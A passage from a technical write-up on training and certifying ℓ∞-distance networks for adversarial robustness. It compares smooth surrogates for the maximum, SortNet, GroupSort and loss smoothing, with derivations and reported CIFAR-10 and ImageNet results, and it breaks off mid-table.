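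Neurons that act as maxima do not have this problem, because their weights keep every coordinate distance zᵢ far from zero and on the same side of it. With weights of −10 and inputs between −1 and 1, every zᵢ is at least 9, so the opposing terms are negligible even at β = 1. The slope is practically one, compared with nearly 2.9 for the same neuron under the ℓp relaxation at p = 8.

#### Choosing and raising β

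Unlike the effect of p, the effect of β depends on the scale of the distances. Under log-sum-exp, a coordinate whose distance is g below the largest has a relative weight of e^(−βg). Under the ℓp norm, its relative weight depends on the ratio of the two distances. For small g, the two weights agree if β is about (p − 1)/m, where m is the largest distance. For a neuron with random normal weights, m is about 4, so p = 8 corresponds to a β of roughly 2.

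Identity-map initialisation also needs β to be about that large. For inputs near zero, the copied input has a distance of 10, but thousands of small terms also contribute to the smooth maximum. At β = 0.5, the derivative with respect to the copied input is about 0.01, so the neuron copies almost nothing. The derivative rises to 0.57 at β = 1 and above 0.999 at β = 2.

Because the network is 1-Lipschitz at every β, it can be certified even when its forward pass is not exact. In any epoch, a margin of 16/255 proves that the current network is robust at 8/255. A researcher could therefore plot certified accuracy throughout training, and a hinge threshold just above 2ε would have the same meaning in every epoch.

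Because no layer amplifies errors from earlier layers, the approximation errors add up across layers instead of multiplying. At β = 1000, each score of the smooth six-layer CIFAR-10 network is within 0.055 of the exact network's score. That is close to the required margin of 0.063, so training should still end with some epochs on the exact network if that network will be used afterwards.

Large exponentials overflow. Asadi and Littman give the usual remedy of subtracting the largest value before exponentiating and adding it back afterwards. A faster method works while β is small. Since e^(β(x−w)) equals e^(βx) · e^(−βw), the sums for a whole layer can be computed with two ordinary matrix products, which graphics cards compute very efficiently. With weights of −10 and 32-bit arithmetic, this works up to a β of about 8, after which the products overflow.

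### What smoothness costs

A Lipschitz constant of one describes the response when all inputs move together, but the response to a single input can be much weaker. Suppose 3072 inputs are all 0 and one of them switches to 1, as in the OR function. The exact maximum rises by 1. Log-sum-exp rises by 0.001 at β = 2, 0.085 at β = 8, 0.60 at β = 20 and 0.92 at β = 100. At small β, log-sum-exp is close to an average with weights of 1/3072, and such a weighted sum cannot compute OR with a useful margin.

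The ℓp norm does better than log-sum-exp here because, with all weights at zero, the distance rises from 0 to 1 at any p. A distance network trained with log-sum-exp may be unable to use its most valuable operation until β is well above its starting value, so a small starting value could waste the early epochs.

Other smooth functions cannot avoid this drawback entirely. In *Optimal Approximation*, Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020) studied functions that turn d values into d probabilities such that the average of the values, weighted by these probabilities, is within δ of the maximum. The Lipschitz constants of these functions measure how fast the probabilities change as the values change. For log-sum-exp, the probabilities are the gradient, so the paper's lower bound on these constants limits how smooth the gradient can be.

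Softmax meets the requirement with β = log(d)/δ. When the inputs change by r in the ℓ∞ norm, the probabilities then change by at most 2βr in total. Epasto and colleagues proved that no alternative can improve on log(d)/δ by more than a constant factor for input changes measured in this norm. For 5120 inputs and δ = 0.1, β has to be about 85.

They also constructed a piecewise linear alternative that gives no weight to any value more than δ below the maximum. They regard this sparsity as an advantage for classification. In a distance network, however, inputs below that cutoff would get no gradient, which would bring back the problem the relaxation is meant to solve.

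Another theorem in the same paper covers errors measured as a percentage of the maximum, as the ℓp norm's error is. Probabilities that guarantee a bound on this kind of error can still change arbitrarily fast. For example, at p = 8 the ℓp norm of two distances, 0.001 and 0.002, has derivatives of about 0.008 and 0.997, and changing each distance by 0.001 can swap the derivatives. Under log-sum-exp at β = 2, both weights stay within 0.001 of one half.

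*An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing* (Samakhoana and Grimmer, 2025) bounds how closely a smooth convex function can approximate the maximum of d inputs from above. Log-sum-exp at β = 1 exceeds the maximum by up to log(d). For large d, any convex function that never falls below the maximum, and whose gradient changes no faster than that of log-sum-exp, must exceed the maximum somewhere by at least about 0.81 · log(d). Functions with a smaller maximum error than log-sum-exp exist for every d, and the paper gives the best possible ones for two and three inputs, but for wide layers they could reduce the error by at most a fifth.

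### Why the softmax-weighted average amplifies

One way to smooth the maximum is to multiply each input by its softmax weight and add the products. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), which smooths long chains of maxima and minima so that fewer gradients are zero, offers this weighted average and log-sum-exp as alternatives. Both approach the exact maximum as β rises, with an error of at most log(d)/β, but their Lipschitz constants differ.

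Write πᵢ for the softmax weight of input i and B for the weighted average. The derivative with respect to xᵢ is

πᵢ · (1 + β(xᵢ − B)).

These derivatives add up to one, but the derivative is negative for any input more than 1/β below the average. Raising such an input increases its weight, which lowers the average by more than the input's own rise raises it. The function therefore violates the first condition, and the absolute values of the derivatives add up to more than one.

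With inputs 0 and 1 and β = 3, the average is 0.953 and the derivatives are −0.088 and 1.088. Their absolute values add up to 1.18. For two inputs, the largest possible sum is about 1.20.

The problem is worse with many low inputs. Suppose one of 5120 inputs is high, the other 5119 are equal and low, and the high input has as much weight as all the others together. This happens when β times the gap between the high and low values equals log(5119), or 8.54. The derivative with respect to the high input is then 2.64, the derivatives with respect to the low inputs add up to −1.64, and the absolute values of all the derivatives add up to 4.27. For the plain ℓp norm at p = 8, this absolute sum is at most 2.91.

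Raising β does not fix this, because the slope depends only on the product of β and the gap. At β = 854, a gap of 0.01 gives the same slope of 4.27. The ℓp norm's constant falls towards one during training, but the constant of the softmax-weighted average over unrestricted inputs is the same at every β.

An example of the damage comes from reinforcement learning, where value iteration repeatedly applies an operator to its own output, much as a network stacks layers. It converges to a unique answer if the operator is a non-expansion. Asadi and Littman built a decision problem with two states and two actions in which the softmax-weighted average at β = 16.55 has two stable answers, and a learning algorithm kept jumping between them. With mellowmax at the same setting, the updates converged quickly to a single answer.

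A surrogate whose Lipschitz constant exceeds one does not always hurt performance in practice. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) replaced the maximum with the softmax-weighted average in the target networks of deep Q-networks, which learn action values from experience, and test scores improved. But those experiments did not involve certifying a margin, so they provide little reason to accept the larger constant here.

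The problem is how quickly the weights change, and a different weighting can avoid it. *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (2022) proves that a weighted average of two values is monotonic if the weights come from a sigmoid built on x/(1 + |x|). If the larger value leads by g, the smaller one gets a weight of 1/(2(1 + g)). The derivative of the average with respect to the smaller value is then 1/(2(1 + g)²), which is always positive. The weights depend only on the difference between the values, so the average also meets the second condition and its Lipschitz constant is one. A maximum over 5120 inputs would need a tree with 13 rounds of these comparisons.

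### Dividing the ℓp norm by its bound

Dividing an ℓp distance by d^(1/p) gives the power mean of the coordinate distances and lowers the Lipschitz constant to one. For a hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network at p = 8, the divisor is 2.91, so the sum of absolute derivatives ranges from 0.34 to 1 instead of from 1 to 2.91.

The division leaves the ratio between the slopes unchanged. A neuron that copies one input now has a slope of about 0.34, and a neuron that acts as a maximum has a slope of nearly 1. The divisor only determines how much of the spread appears as slopes above 1 in the maximum neurons and how much as slopes below 1 in the copying neurons. A compromise divisor of 1.71 would leave slopes from 0.59 to 1.71.

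Log-sum-exp is different because a copying neuron and a maximum neuron can both have slopes close to one at the same β, as the two described above do at β = 2.

#### The equivalence with a higher threshold

The normalised network computes the same functions as the original relaxed network, except that its scores are divided by the overall Lipschitz bound. The proof matches the two networks layer by layer.

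Let dₗ be the input width of layer l, let cₗ = dₗ^(−1/p) be its normalising factor, and let Cₗ = c₁ · c₂ · … · cₗ, with C₀ = 1. If the original network has weights w and biases b, then layer l of the normalised network has weights Cₗ₋₁ · w and biases Cₗ · b.

Suppose layer l of the normalised network receives Cₗ₋₁ times the vector x that the same layer of the original network receives. Each of its neurons then outputs

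cₗ · ‖Cₗ₋₁x − Cₗ₋₁w‖ₚ + Cₗb = Cₗ · (‖x − w‖ₚ + b).

This is Cₗ times the output of the original neuron, so the assumption also holds for the next layer. It holds for the first layer because both networks receive the same image and C₀ = 1. The argument still holds with mean-shift normalisation, since the batch means shrink by the same factor as the outputs.

For L layers of equal width d, the scores therefore shrink by exactly d^(L/p). In the CIFAR-10 network the factor is e^(50.7/p), or 568 at p = 8. If an image has a margin m in the original network, its hinge loss in the normalised network is

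max(θ − m/568, 0) = max(568θ − m, 0) / 568.

Apart from the constant factor in front, this is the original network's hinge loss with a threshold of 568θ. Normalising every neuron therefore amounts to raising the threshold in proportion to the bound. With θ = 16/255, the equivalent threshold in the original network is 35.6 at p = 8, 1.5 at p = 16 and 0.10 at p = 100.

An image then has zero loss only if the relaxed network is provably robust within a radius of θ/2 around it. Amplification can still lower the loss, but no longer to zero for an image near the decision boundary.

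However, the threshold is probably too strict early in training. The estimated amplification of a freshly initialised network is about 3.6, and a network with that constant needs a margin of only 0.23 to certify 8/255. With a threshold of 35.6, almost every image has a positive loss, so the hinge loss again maximises the average margin regardless of ε.

#### Where the equivalence stops

The two networks can represent the same functions, but training may lead them to different ones. At p = 8, each weight in the last layer of the normalised network is 1/195 of the corresponding weight in the original network. Adam's steps are roughly the size of the learning rate in both networks, so relative to the weights, they are about 195 times larger in the normalised network's last layer.

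Normalisation shrinks the gradients in the first layer by a factor of 568. Adam compensates for most of this, but not when the gradients are near its epsilon of 10⁻¹⁰. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁹ in the original network would produce 91% of a full step, while the corresponding gradient in the normalised network would produce less than 2%.

The matching also changes with p. If p rises while the stored weights stay the same, the original weights they correspond to change, so changing p disturbs the two networks in different ways.

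It is simpler to leave the network unchanged and multiply θ by e^(50.7/p) in the loss. This takes one line of code and isolates the effect of the threshold from all changes to the weights and gradients inside the network.

In the combined loss, only the hinge term needs the larger threshold. Cross-entropy has a learned factor s that can offset any constant scaling of the scores, but only slowly. With a learning rate of 0.006 and 98 updates per epoch, s can grow by about 0.6 per epoch, or 59 over the first 100 epochs. If the neurons themselves are normalised, s should therefore start at 568 instead of 1.

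### Smoothing a minimum

Negating the inputs and output of log-sum-exp gives a smooth minimum with a Lipschitz constant of one and an error of at most log(d)/β. For positive inputs, the negative-power sum (Σ xᵢ^(−p))^(−1/p) also approaches the minimum as p grows.

For positive inputs xᵢ, the smooth minimum f = (Σ xᵢ^(−p))^(−1/p) has derivative (f/xᵢ)^(p+1) with respect to xᵢ. The p-th powers of the ratios f/xᵢ add up to one, so no ratio exceeds one, and raising the exponent from p to p + 1 cannot increase the sum. The derivatives therefore add up to at most one. For inputs of 0.2 and 0.3 at p = 8, f is 0.199 and the derivatives are 0.958 and 0.025, which add up to 0.98.

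The sum is smallest when all inputs are equal. For 5120 equal inputs at p = 8 it is 0.34, the same as the lowest slope of the normalised ℓp norm. A chain of such minima cannot amplify a perturbation, but it can shrink signals and gradients severely. Six layers at the lowest slope would leave about 0.0016 of the signal.

Replacing the sum by an average scales the smooth maximum down but multiplies the smooth minimum by d^(1/p), so the minimum's slopes range from 1 to d^(1/p) and it can amplify changes in its inputs. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026) uses averages for both operations in networks that take the minimum over several group maxima, so both effects can occur. That may be harmless, since those networks guarantee monotonicity and have no Lipschitz certificate. In a certified network, the safe combination is an average for the maximum and a plain sum for the minimum.

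*Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* computes these power means as log-sum-exp functions of the logarithms of the inputs, which avoids overflow.

### Evidence from trained networks

The closest evidence that log-sum-exp works in training comes from networks built from explicit minima and maxima. Classical min-max networks compute the minimum of several group maxima and guarantee that the output never falls when certain inputs rise. *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (Igel, 2023) attributes their tendency to get stuck in poor solutions to zero partial derivatives, which are also the problem with exact ℓ∞ distances. Replacing min and max with strictly increasing smooth versions alleviated this problem. In Igel's experiments, the smooth networks generalised no worse than other monotonic models and needed less computation than state-of-the-art neural ones.

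*Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) uses such a network, smoothed with log-sum-exp. Every unit contributes to the output, and the network's slope is a softmax-weighted average of the units' slopes, up to a common scaling factor. The smoothing itself therefore never makes the network steeper than its steepest unit.

This evidence applies only partly to certifiably robust networks. The networks in those studies apply smooth maxima and minima to linear units, whose slopes can grow, and they don't need to be certified against perturbations. They also have one minimum above one layer of maxima, so attenuation has little chance to build up, whereas an ℓ∞-distance net for CIFAR-10 stacks six layers with thousands of inputs to each neuron.

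Nobody appears to have published an ℓ∞-distance net trained with log-sum-exp, mellowmax or the normalised ℓp norm, although such an experiment may exist under another name. Zhang and colleagues compared losses using only the plain ℓp relaxation. It is therefore unknown whether any of the other three surrogates would raise certified accuracy.

Three training runs on CIFAR-10 could narrow this down, all with the original hinge loss and the best threshold for each:

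1. the plain ℓp relaxation with a fixed threshold, as a baseline;
2. the plain ℓp relaxation with the threshold multiplied by e^(50.7/p);
3. log-sum-exp with β rising from about 2 to 1000.

The second run changes the loss but not the gradients inside the neurons. If its result approaches the 40.06% reached with the combined loss, most of the original shortfall came from thresholds that were too easy to pass. If it stays near 33%, the cause could still be that the stricter threshold tends to turn the loss into an average margin, so the share of images with zero loss also has to be recorded.

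The third run removes the inflation itself, so its best threshold on the training images should be close to 2ε. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because log-sum-exp responds weakly to single inputs at small β and its gradients become sparse at large β. At β = 1000, a coordinate 0.1 below the maximum has a relative weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which 32-bit arithmetic can barely distinguish from zero. Repeating the run with β starting at 5, 10 and 20 would show how much the weak response early in training contributes to a poor result.

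## Keeping the exact operations and smoothing something else

All the surrogates so far change the function that the network computes, so training has to return to the exact maximum at the end. Other methods keep the exact maximum, minimum or sort and try to get denser gradients by masking inputs at random, sorting values instead of discarding all but the largest, altering only the backward pass, or averaging the loss over small changes to the weights.

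### SortNet: a maximum over random subsets

A maximum depends on one input, but a weighted sum of all the order statistics depends on every input. Zhang and colleagues built SortNet on this idea in 2022. Each neuron adds a bias to every input, applies an activation function, sorts the results and takes a weighted sum:

u(x) = Σₖ wₖ · v₍ₖ₎, where v = σ(x + b).

Here v₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest entry of v, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most one. Every order statistic is 1-Lipschitz, so the neuron is too. Putting all the weight on the largest entry and using the absolute value as the activation gives the ℓ∞-distance neuron.

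Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would be slow. Zhang and colleagues avoid it during training by fixing the weights to a geometric series, wₖ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), with ρ between 0 and 1. For non-negative v, the weighted sum then equals an average over random masks:

Σₖ (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1) · v₍ₖ₎ = E[maxᵢ sᵢvᵢ].

Each sᵢ is independently 1 with probability 1 − ρ and 0 otherwise. The masked maximum equals the k-th largest entry when the mask keeps that entry and removes the k − 1 larger ones. This happens with probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), which is the entry's weight. The entries must be non-negative because a removed entry counts as zero, which would exceed any negative entries that remain.

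For v = (5, 3, 1) and ρ = 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the weighted sum is 2.5 + 0.75 + 0.125 = 3.375. The eight possible masks are equally likely. Four keep the 5, two remove it and keep the 3, one keeps only the 1, and one removes everything. The average maximum is (4 · 5 + 2 · 3 + 1 + 0)/8 = 27/8 = 3.375, the same as the weighted sum.

#### Why SortNet still needs the ℓp relaxation

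Masking spreads the gradient over only a few entries. At ρ = 0.15, the value Zhang and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the largest entry receives 85% of the average gradient, the next 12.75% and the third 1.9%. The remaining thousands of entries share about 0.3%.

SortNet training therefore combines the masks with the ℓp relaxation. On CIFAR-10, p stays at 8 for 200 epochs, rises to 1000 by epoch 2950 and is infinite for the last 50. A neuron takes an exact maximum over a random subset only in those last epochs.

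The masks barely reduce the inflation. They remove 15% of the neurons in each hidden layer but none of the pixels, so each of the five later layers takes about 4350 inputs instead of 5120. At p = 8, this lowers the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant from 568 to about 513. SortNet also uses a loss much like the combined loss. Its results therefore cannot show whether training improves when inflation disappears.

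The masking identity is exact for one neuron with fixed inputs, but not for a stack of layers. When inputs fluctuate, the average of their maximum is at least as high as the maximum of their averages, so the masked network's average scores can differ from those of the finished network. This doesn't affect the certificate, because the finished network computes the sorted sum directly. It uses only the ten largest entries, and dropping the rest changes a neuron's output by at most ρ¹⁰ times the largest entry, or less than a hundred-millionth of that entry at ρ = 0.15. The remaining weights still add up to less than one.

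The geometric weights, however, weaken signals in the finished network. A neuron that should react to a single input has a slope of only 0.85 at ρ = 0.15, so five such layers in a row reduce the signal to 44%. The network can compensate by carrying the same signal in several neurons. If two copies rank highest, their combined slope is 0.98.

#### Results and cost

SortNet's best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 are 40.39% at ε = 8/255 and 56.94% at ε = 2/255. On ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels and with 1000 classes, its best result is 9.54% at ε = 1/255. The appendix describes the reported figures as medians of eight runs, but the main results tables contain the best runs:

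| Dataset and ε | Network | Best of eight runs | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 40.39% | 40.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SortNet | 56.67% | 56.22% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SortNet + MLP | 56.94% | 56.47% |
| ImageNet 64 × 64, 1/255 | SortNet + MLP, larger version | 9.54% | 9.41% |

The MLP in these networks is an ordinary two-layer network on top of the SortNet layers. It is not 1-Lipschitz, so its part of the certificate comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the lowest and highest value each neuron can take.

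At 8/255, SortNet's median over eight runs is only 0.02 percentage points above the ℓ∞-distance net's eight-run median of 40.06% with the combined loss. The SortNet runs range from 39.29% to 40.39%, so there is no evidence of a real difference at this radius. The advantage is clearer at 2/255, where the worst of the eight plain SortNet runs reached 55.97%, compared with 54.12% for the distance net.

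Zhang and colleagues also varied ρ from 0 to 0.5 while keeping the rest of the training the same. Certified accuracy typically peaked near ρ = 0.3, often more than five points above the result at ρ = 0, where SortNet becomes an ℓ∞-distance net. But these runs did not use the identity-map initialisation that helped the earlier distance nets, and better training closes most of that gap at 8/255.

It is also unclear why a positive ρ helps. Zhang and colleagues mention two possible reasons. The finished network can use more order statistics, and random masks may reduce overfitting as dropout does. When they extended the distance net's training to 3000 epochs, its certified accuracy did not improve or even fell, possibly because of overfitting. The dropout-like effect is therefore a plausible explanation. Training with an explicit sort and no masks would separate the two effects but require much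 more computation.

The masks also reduce computation because they remove neurons from consecutive layers. A training epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 14.0 seconds on an RTX 3090, compared with 18.9 for the distance net, but certifying the test set takes 8.0 seconds, compared with 1.7. The full 3000 epochs take nearly 12 hours. With 1800 epochs, which take about as long as the distance net's 1300, SortNet reached 39.81% at 8/255 and 56.05% at 2/255. The larger ImageNet network took about four days to train on two graphics cards.

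### Sorting in small groups

Sorting loses no gradient if every sorted value goes on to the next layer. GroupSort, which Anil, Lucas and Grosse introduced in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group in descending order. The practical version, MaxMin, uses groups of two, so (0.2, 0.7, −0.3, 0.4) becomes (0.7, 0.2, 0.4, −0.3). Norm-constrained linear layers before and after the sort mix the values.

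Sorting only rearranges the values, so each output matches a different input and has a slope of one with respect to that input alone. The backward pass therefore returns the whole gradient in a different order, and training needs no smooth surrogate.

The limitation is that pairwise sorting can combine only two values at a time. Finding the largest of eight inputs takes three rounds, as in a knockout tournament. Zhang and colleagues proved that the linear layers in between cannot shorten the process. A MaxMin network with M linear layers cannot approximate any order statistic of d inputs to arbitrary accuracy unless M exceeds log₂ d rounded up, regardless of width. If M is at most log₂ d rounded down, its error somewhere on inputs between 0 and 1 is at least

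1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d.

Computing the maximum requires 11 layers for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and 13 layers for the 3072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. With four layers, the error for the 784 pixels is at least 0.495, hardly better than that of a constant output.

Arbitrary logical functions require far more depth. If a MaxMin network computes a function of d binary inputs, so does a network with the same layers and widths in which each neuron has at most one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. This second network is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs each. A circuit of depth M with one output needs fewer than 2^(M+1) gates, while most functions of d binary inputs require on the order of 2^d/d gates, so the depth must grow in proportion to d. An ℓ∞-distance net needs only two layers, though they may have to be very wide.

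Larger groups would reduce the depth, but they take a lot of computation to sort and make training harder. Deep MaxMin networks are also hard to train, and earlier experiments used at most four layers. The sort passes gradients through intact, but the constrained linear layers can still shrink them.

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the MaxMin network in Zhang and colleagues' comparison has a clean accuracy of 97.0% but a certified accuracy of only 2.0%. Loose certificates explain part of this gap, but accuracy under a PGD attack is also only 34.0%, so the attack does change the network's prediction on most images. At ε = 0.1, certified accuracy is 79.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 to insufficient depth, which fits their theorem. But clean accuracy is 97.0% at both radii, so the two results may come from one network that was not trained specifically for the larger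 radius.

The depth problem is specific to perturbations like ℓ∞. For Euclidean perturbations, MaxMin can represent the same functions as the absolute value. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled 1-Lipschitz networks with an exact absolute-value-type activation to between one and two billion parameters.

### An exact forward pass with a smooth gradient

Another option is to smooth only the backward pass. Every neuron still computes the exact ℓ∞ distance, and the loss uses the resulting scores, but the backward pass replaces each neuron's exact derivative with that of the ℓp distance or log-sum-exp. The analysis below comes from the formulas for these derivatives, not from training results.

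The Lipschitz constant stays at one because it depends only on how the scores change with the input, which the forward pass alone determines. The backward pass affects only which weights training reaches. Margins can therefore certify images in every epoch, as with log-sum-exp, but here training never has to change the function.

The drawback is a biased gradient, which differs systematically from the true gradient of the loss. The bias is harmless for a single neuron because the smooth derivative has the correct sign for the leading coordinate, so a small step against the smooth gradient still lowers the neuron's output. But when several neurons share an input, the bias can reverse the direction of training.

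Suppose the loss is A − B₁ − B₂ − B₃ − B₄, where A and the four B's are neurons that all read a hidden value h. In A, h has by far the largest distance. In each B, h has a distance of 0.9 and another input has a distance of 1. In all five neurons, h's distance grows as h rises. A small rise in h increases A and leaves the B's unchanged, so the exact loss has a slope of +1 in h and training should lower h. At p = 8, the smooth derivative with respect to h is about 1 in A and 0.35 in each B. The total is 1 − 4 · 0.35 = −0.4, so training raises h and the loss goes up.

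Continuing in this wrong direction can still lower the exact loss. Once h has risen by 0.1, its distance is the largest in all four B's too, and they start to rise with it. After h has risen by about 0.13, the exact loss is back at its starting value, and it keeps falling as h rises further. The smooth gradient includes contributions from inputs that are close to becoming the largest, which the exact gradient leaves out. Following the smooth gradient can raise the exact loss when the step is too small to make one of those inputs the largest.

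The smooth gradient is also generally not the gradient of any single loss function. Training can therefore move away from a minimum of the exact loss, or stop where that loss could still fall. Raising p in the backward pass reduces the bias but makes the gradient sparse again. The ℓp relaxation has the same tradeoff, but here the certificate does not depend on p.

The choice of smooth derivative also affects the scale of the gradients. The ℓp derivatives of a hidden neuron can sum to as much as 2.91 at p = 8, so gradients can still grow from layer to layer during backpropagation, even though the scores do not. Adam cancels this growth if the factor is the same for every image, but if it varies, the images with the largest factors dominate the update. Using the log-sum-exp derivatives instead avoids the growth.

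Another test of the Lipschitz explanation would be to train this way with the original hinge loss and with p rising from 8 in the backward pass. However, the biased gradient could also cause a poor result.

### Smoothing the loss over the weights

Training can also average the loss over small random changes to the weights. The evidence for this comes from ordinary ReLU networks whose certificates use convex relaxations, which are simple bounds that contain every output the network can produce for the perturbed inputs. Certified training minimises the loss at the worst point these bounds allow. IBP gives loose bounds, while CROWN, also known as DeepPoly, gives tighter ones by bounding each neuron between two linear functions.

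#### Why tighter bounds trained worse networks

Tighter bounds certify more images on a given network, but training with them can lower certified accuracy. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations. At ε = 0.3, IBP reached a certified accuracy of 86.8%, while the tighter relaxations reached between 69.8% and 83.7%.

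They also proved that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best weights for it certify at least as many images. hBox, one of the relaxations in the experiment, is strictly tighter than IBP but still did worse, with 83.7%. The problem must therefore be in finding the weights, as the nearest-neighbour construction also suggests for ℓ∞-distance nets.

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the loss, which can be discontinuous in the weights and highly sensitive to small changes in them. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the discontinuity with the one-neuron network ReLU(x + w) + 1, for x between −1 and 1. When w is at or just below zero, DeepPoly's lower bound on the output is 1. When w is just above zero, DeepPoly switches to a different linear bound on the ReLU,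 and the lower bound on the output drops to about 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump.

#### Two ways to estimate the smoothed gradient

Balauca and colleagues replace the loss L(θ) at weights θ with its average over normally distributed noise,

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + η)], where η has standard deviation σ.

This average is provably continuous and infinitely differentiable as long as L does not grow too fast, and it provably has shallower local minima. The noise level σ can be too low or too high. In the paper's plots for a small convolutional network, σ = 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in place, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ made the loss almost flat.

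The average has no convenient formula, so two methods, PGPE and RGS, are used to estimate its gradient. PGPE evaluates the loss at pairs of points θ + η and θ − η, and weights each random direction η by the difference between the two losses. It needs no derivatives, so it works even with relaxations that are not differentiable. RGS averages ordinary gradients computed at a few noisy points, two in these experiments.

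The following certified accuracies are for a small network on MNIST at ε = 0.1:

| Relaxation in training | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (loosest) | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly (tightest) | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

With smoothing, the tightest relaxation gives the best result. The PGPE runs started from adversarially trained networks and the ordinary runs did not, so comparing them does not fully isolate the effect of smoothing. RGS used the same initialisation and training schedule as the ordinary method, so its gain is better evidence that smoothing itself helps. On a larger network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, RGS raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 53.16% to 54.91%, while the best competing method on that architecture reached 53.81%.

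A wider version reached 59.34%, compared with 56.36% for the same competitor, MTL-IBP, and also had higher clean accuracy. However, the comparison shows each method at only one trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) argues that tuning for a single objective can hide how good a method is, and recommends comparing methods over the whole range of trade-offs.

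The benefit disappears at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, DeepPoly with RGS certified 25.25% of test images, while plain IBP certified 29.12%. When training started from the IBP network, DeepPoly with RGS still reached only 29.25%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large perturbations require the strong regularisation that loose bounds impose. If so, a smoother loss removes only one of the obstacles at this radius.

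PGPE and RGS both require a lot of computation. PGPE with 256 loss evaluations per step took 304 GPU-hours for a network with about 5,000 weights. Using 1024 evaluations took 1192 GPU-hours and raised certified accuracy from 94.19% to 94.50%. RGS only doubles the computation needed for DeepPoly training, but DeepPoly already needs a lot. At 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch, the 160 epochs for the CIFAR-10 network take about 350 GPU-hours, while IBP training of the same architecture takes one GPU-hour.

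#### Weight noise in a distance net

Balauca and colleagues tested only ReLU networks, but in ℓ∞-distance nets, weight noise smooths the maximum without increasing the Lipschitz constant. Every noisy copy of such a network is 1-Lipschitz, so the average of the copies' scores is too.

RGS would also be better justified for ℓ∞ distances, which have kinks but no jumps. With a continuous loss such as the hinge loss, the averaged gradient is therefore correct in expectation. With a discontinuous loss, averaging gradients can miss the jumps. For a step function, every sampled gradient is zero, although the smoothed function has a slope.

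Sparse gradients would remain the main problem, because with two noisy copies each neuron passes its gradient to at most two inputs per image. The noise must also be large enough to change which input has the largest distance. In a randomly initialised neuron with 5120 inputs near zero, the two largest distances typically differ by about 0.2, so the σ of 0.001 that Balauca and colleagues used would almost never change which one is largest. A σ near 0.1 would do so regularly, but it would also disturb all the other weights.

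### Removing non-smooth units

Linearity grafting replaces some of the non-smooth units with linear functions, which need no approximation. In a ReLU network, bounds lose precision at unstable units, whose input can be either negative or positive within the permitted perturbation. In *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, Han and Kim (2025) replace some of these units with linear functions γz + ω, whose slope and offset are learnable, and then fine-tune the network with adversarial training.

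Han and Kim choose units by multiplying the width of each unit's range by its largest outgoing weight, working backwards from the last layer. In each layer except the last, they take the top 15% by this score from among the most unstable units, then fill the remaining places with the units that are unstable on the most images. An extra loss term pushes the other unstable units towards being always on or always off. They report that grafting improves certified robustness even without certified training, and that it lowers local Lipschitz constants to a level comparable with those of certifiably trained networks.

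The supporting lemma states that grafting with a slope of at most one cannot increase the local Lipschitz constant. This is false for the exact constant. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is one, but replacing both ReLUs with lines of slope one gives 2x, whose constant is two. The lemma does hold for a cruder bound that adds up the largest possible slope of every path through the network. In this example, that bound is two both before and after grafting.

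Grafting suits ReLU networks because their linear layers and remaining ReLUs can still compute useful functions. Replacing many neurons in an ℓ∞-distance net with linear ones would bring back the limits of constrained weighted sums.

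## Certifying the finished network and comparing results

A certificate applies to the particular function that will classify new images. In an ℓ∞-distance net, that function is the exact network, so inflation during training can lead to poor weights but cannot invalidate a certificate computed at p = ∞.

### The final procedure

Zhang and colleagues end their CIFAR-10 schedule with 50 epochs at p = ∞, using only the capped hinge loss. Their learning rate follows a cosine curve from 0.03 down to zero over the whole run, so it is only about 0.0001 when this phase begins. A weight with a steady gradient can still move by about 0.18 in those epochs, nearly three times the margin of 0.063 that an image needs at ε = 8/255. Certification then takes four steps:

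1. Switch the network to evaluation mode, so that mean-shift normalisation subtracts fixed averages. Averages left over from a finite p don't invalidate the certificate, but they can lower accuracy.
2. Compute every score with the exact maximum, on test images without random crops or flips.
3. Subtract the highest rival score from the correct class's score, and certify the image if the result exceeds 2ε. Here ε must be in the units of the first layer's input. If the code divides each colour channel by its own standard deviation, the channel with the smallest deviation has the largest ε, and that value applies.
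4. Attack the same images with PGD at the same ε. If the attack changes the answer on a certified image, the code contains an error.

The third step is different when the network has an ordinary two-layer network on top of the distance layers. Each output of the distance layers can change by at most ε, so interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from an interval of ±ε around each output. If the distance layers were still relaxed, with Lipschitz constant K, the intervals would have to be ±Kε.

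### Certifying the relaxed network by mistake

Suppose the evaluation code leaves p at a finite value but still assumes a constant of one. For an image with a margin of 16.5/255, the code reports a radius of 8.25/255 at every p. The radius that the calculated bound supports is smaller:

| p | Bound on the constant | Reported radius | Guaranteed radius |
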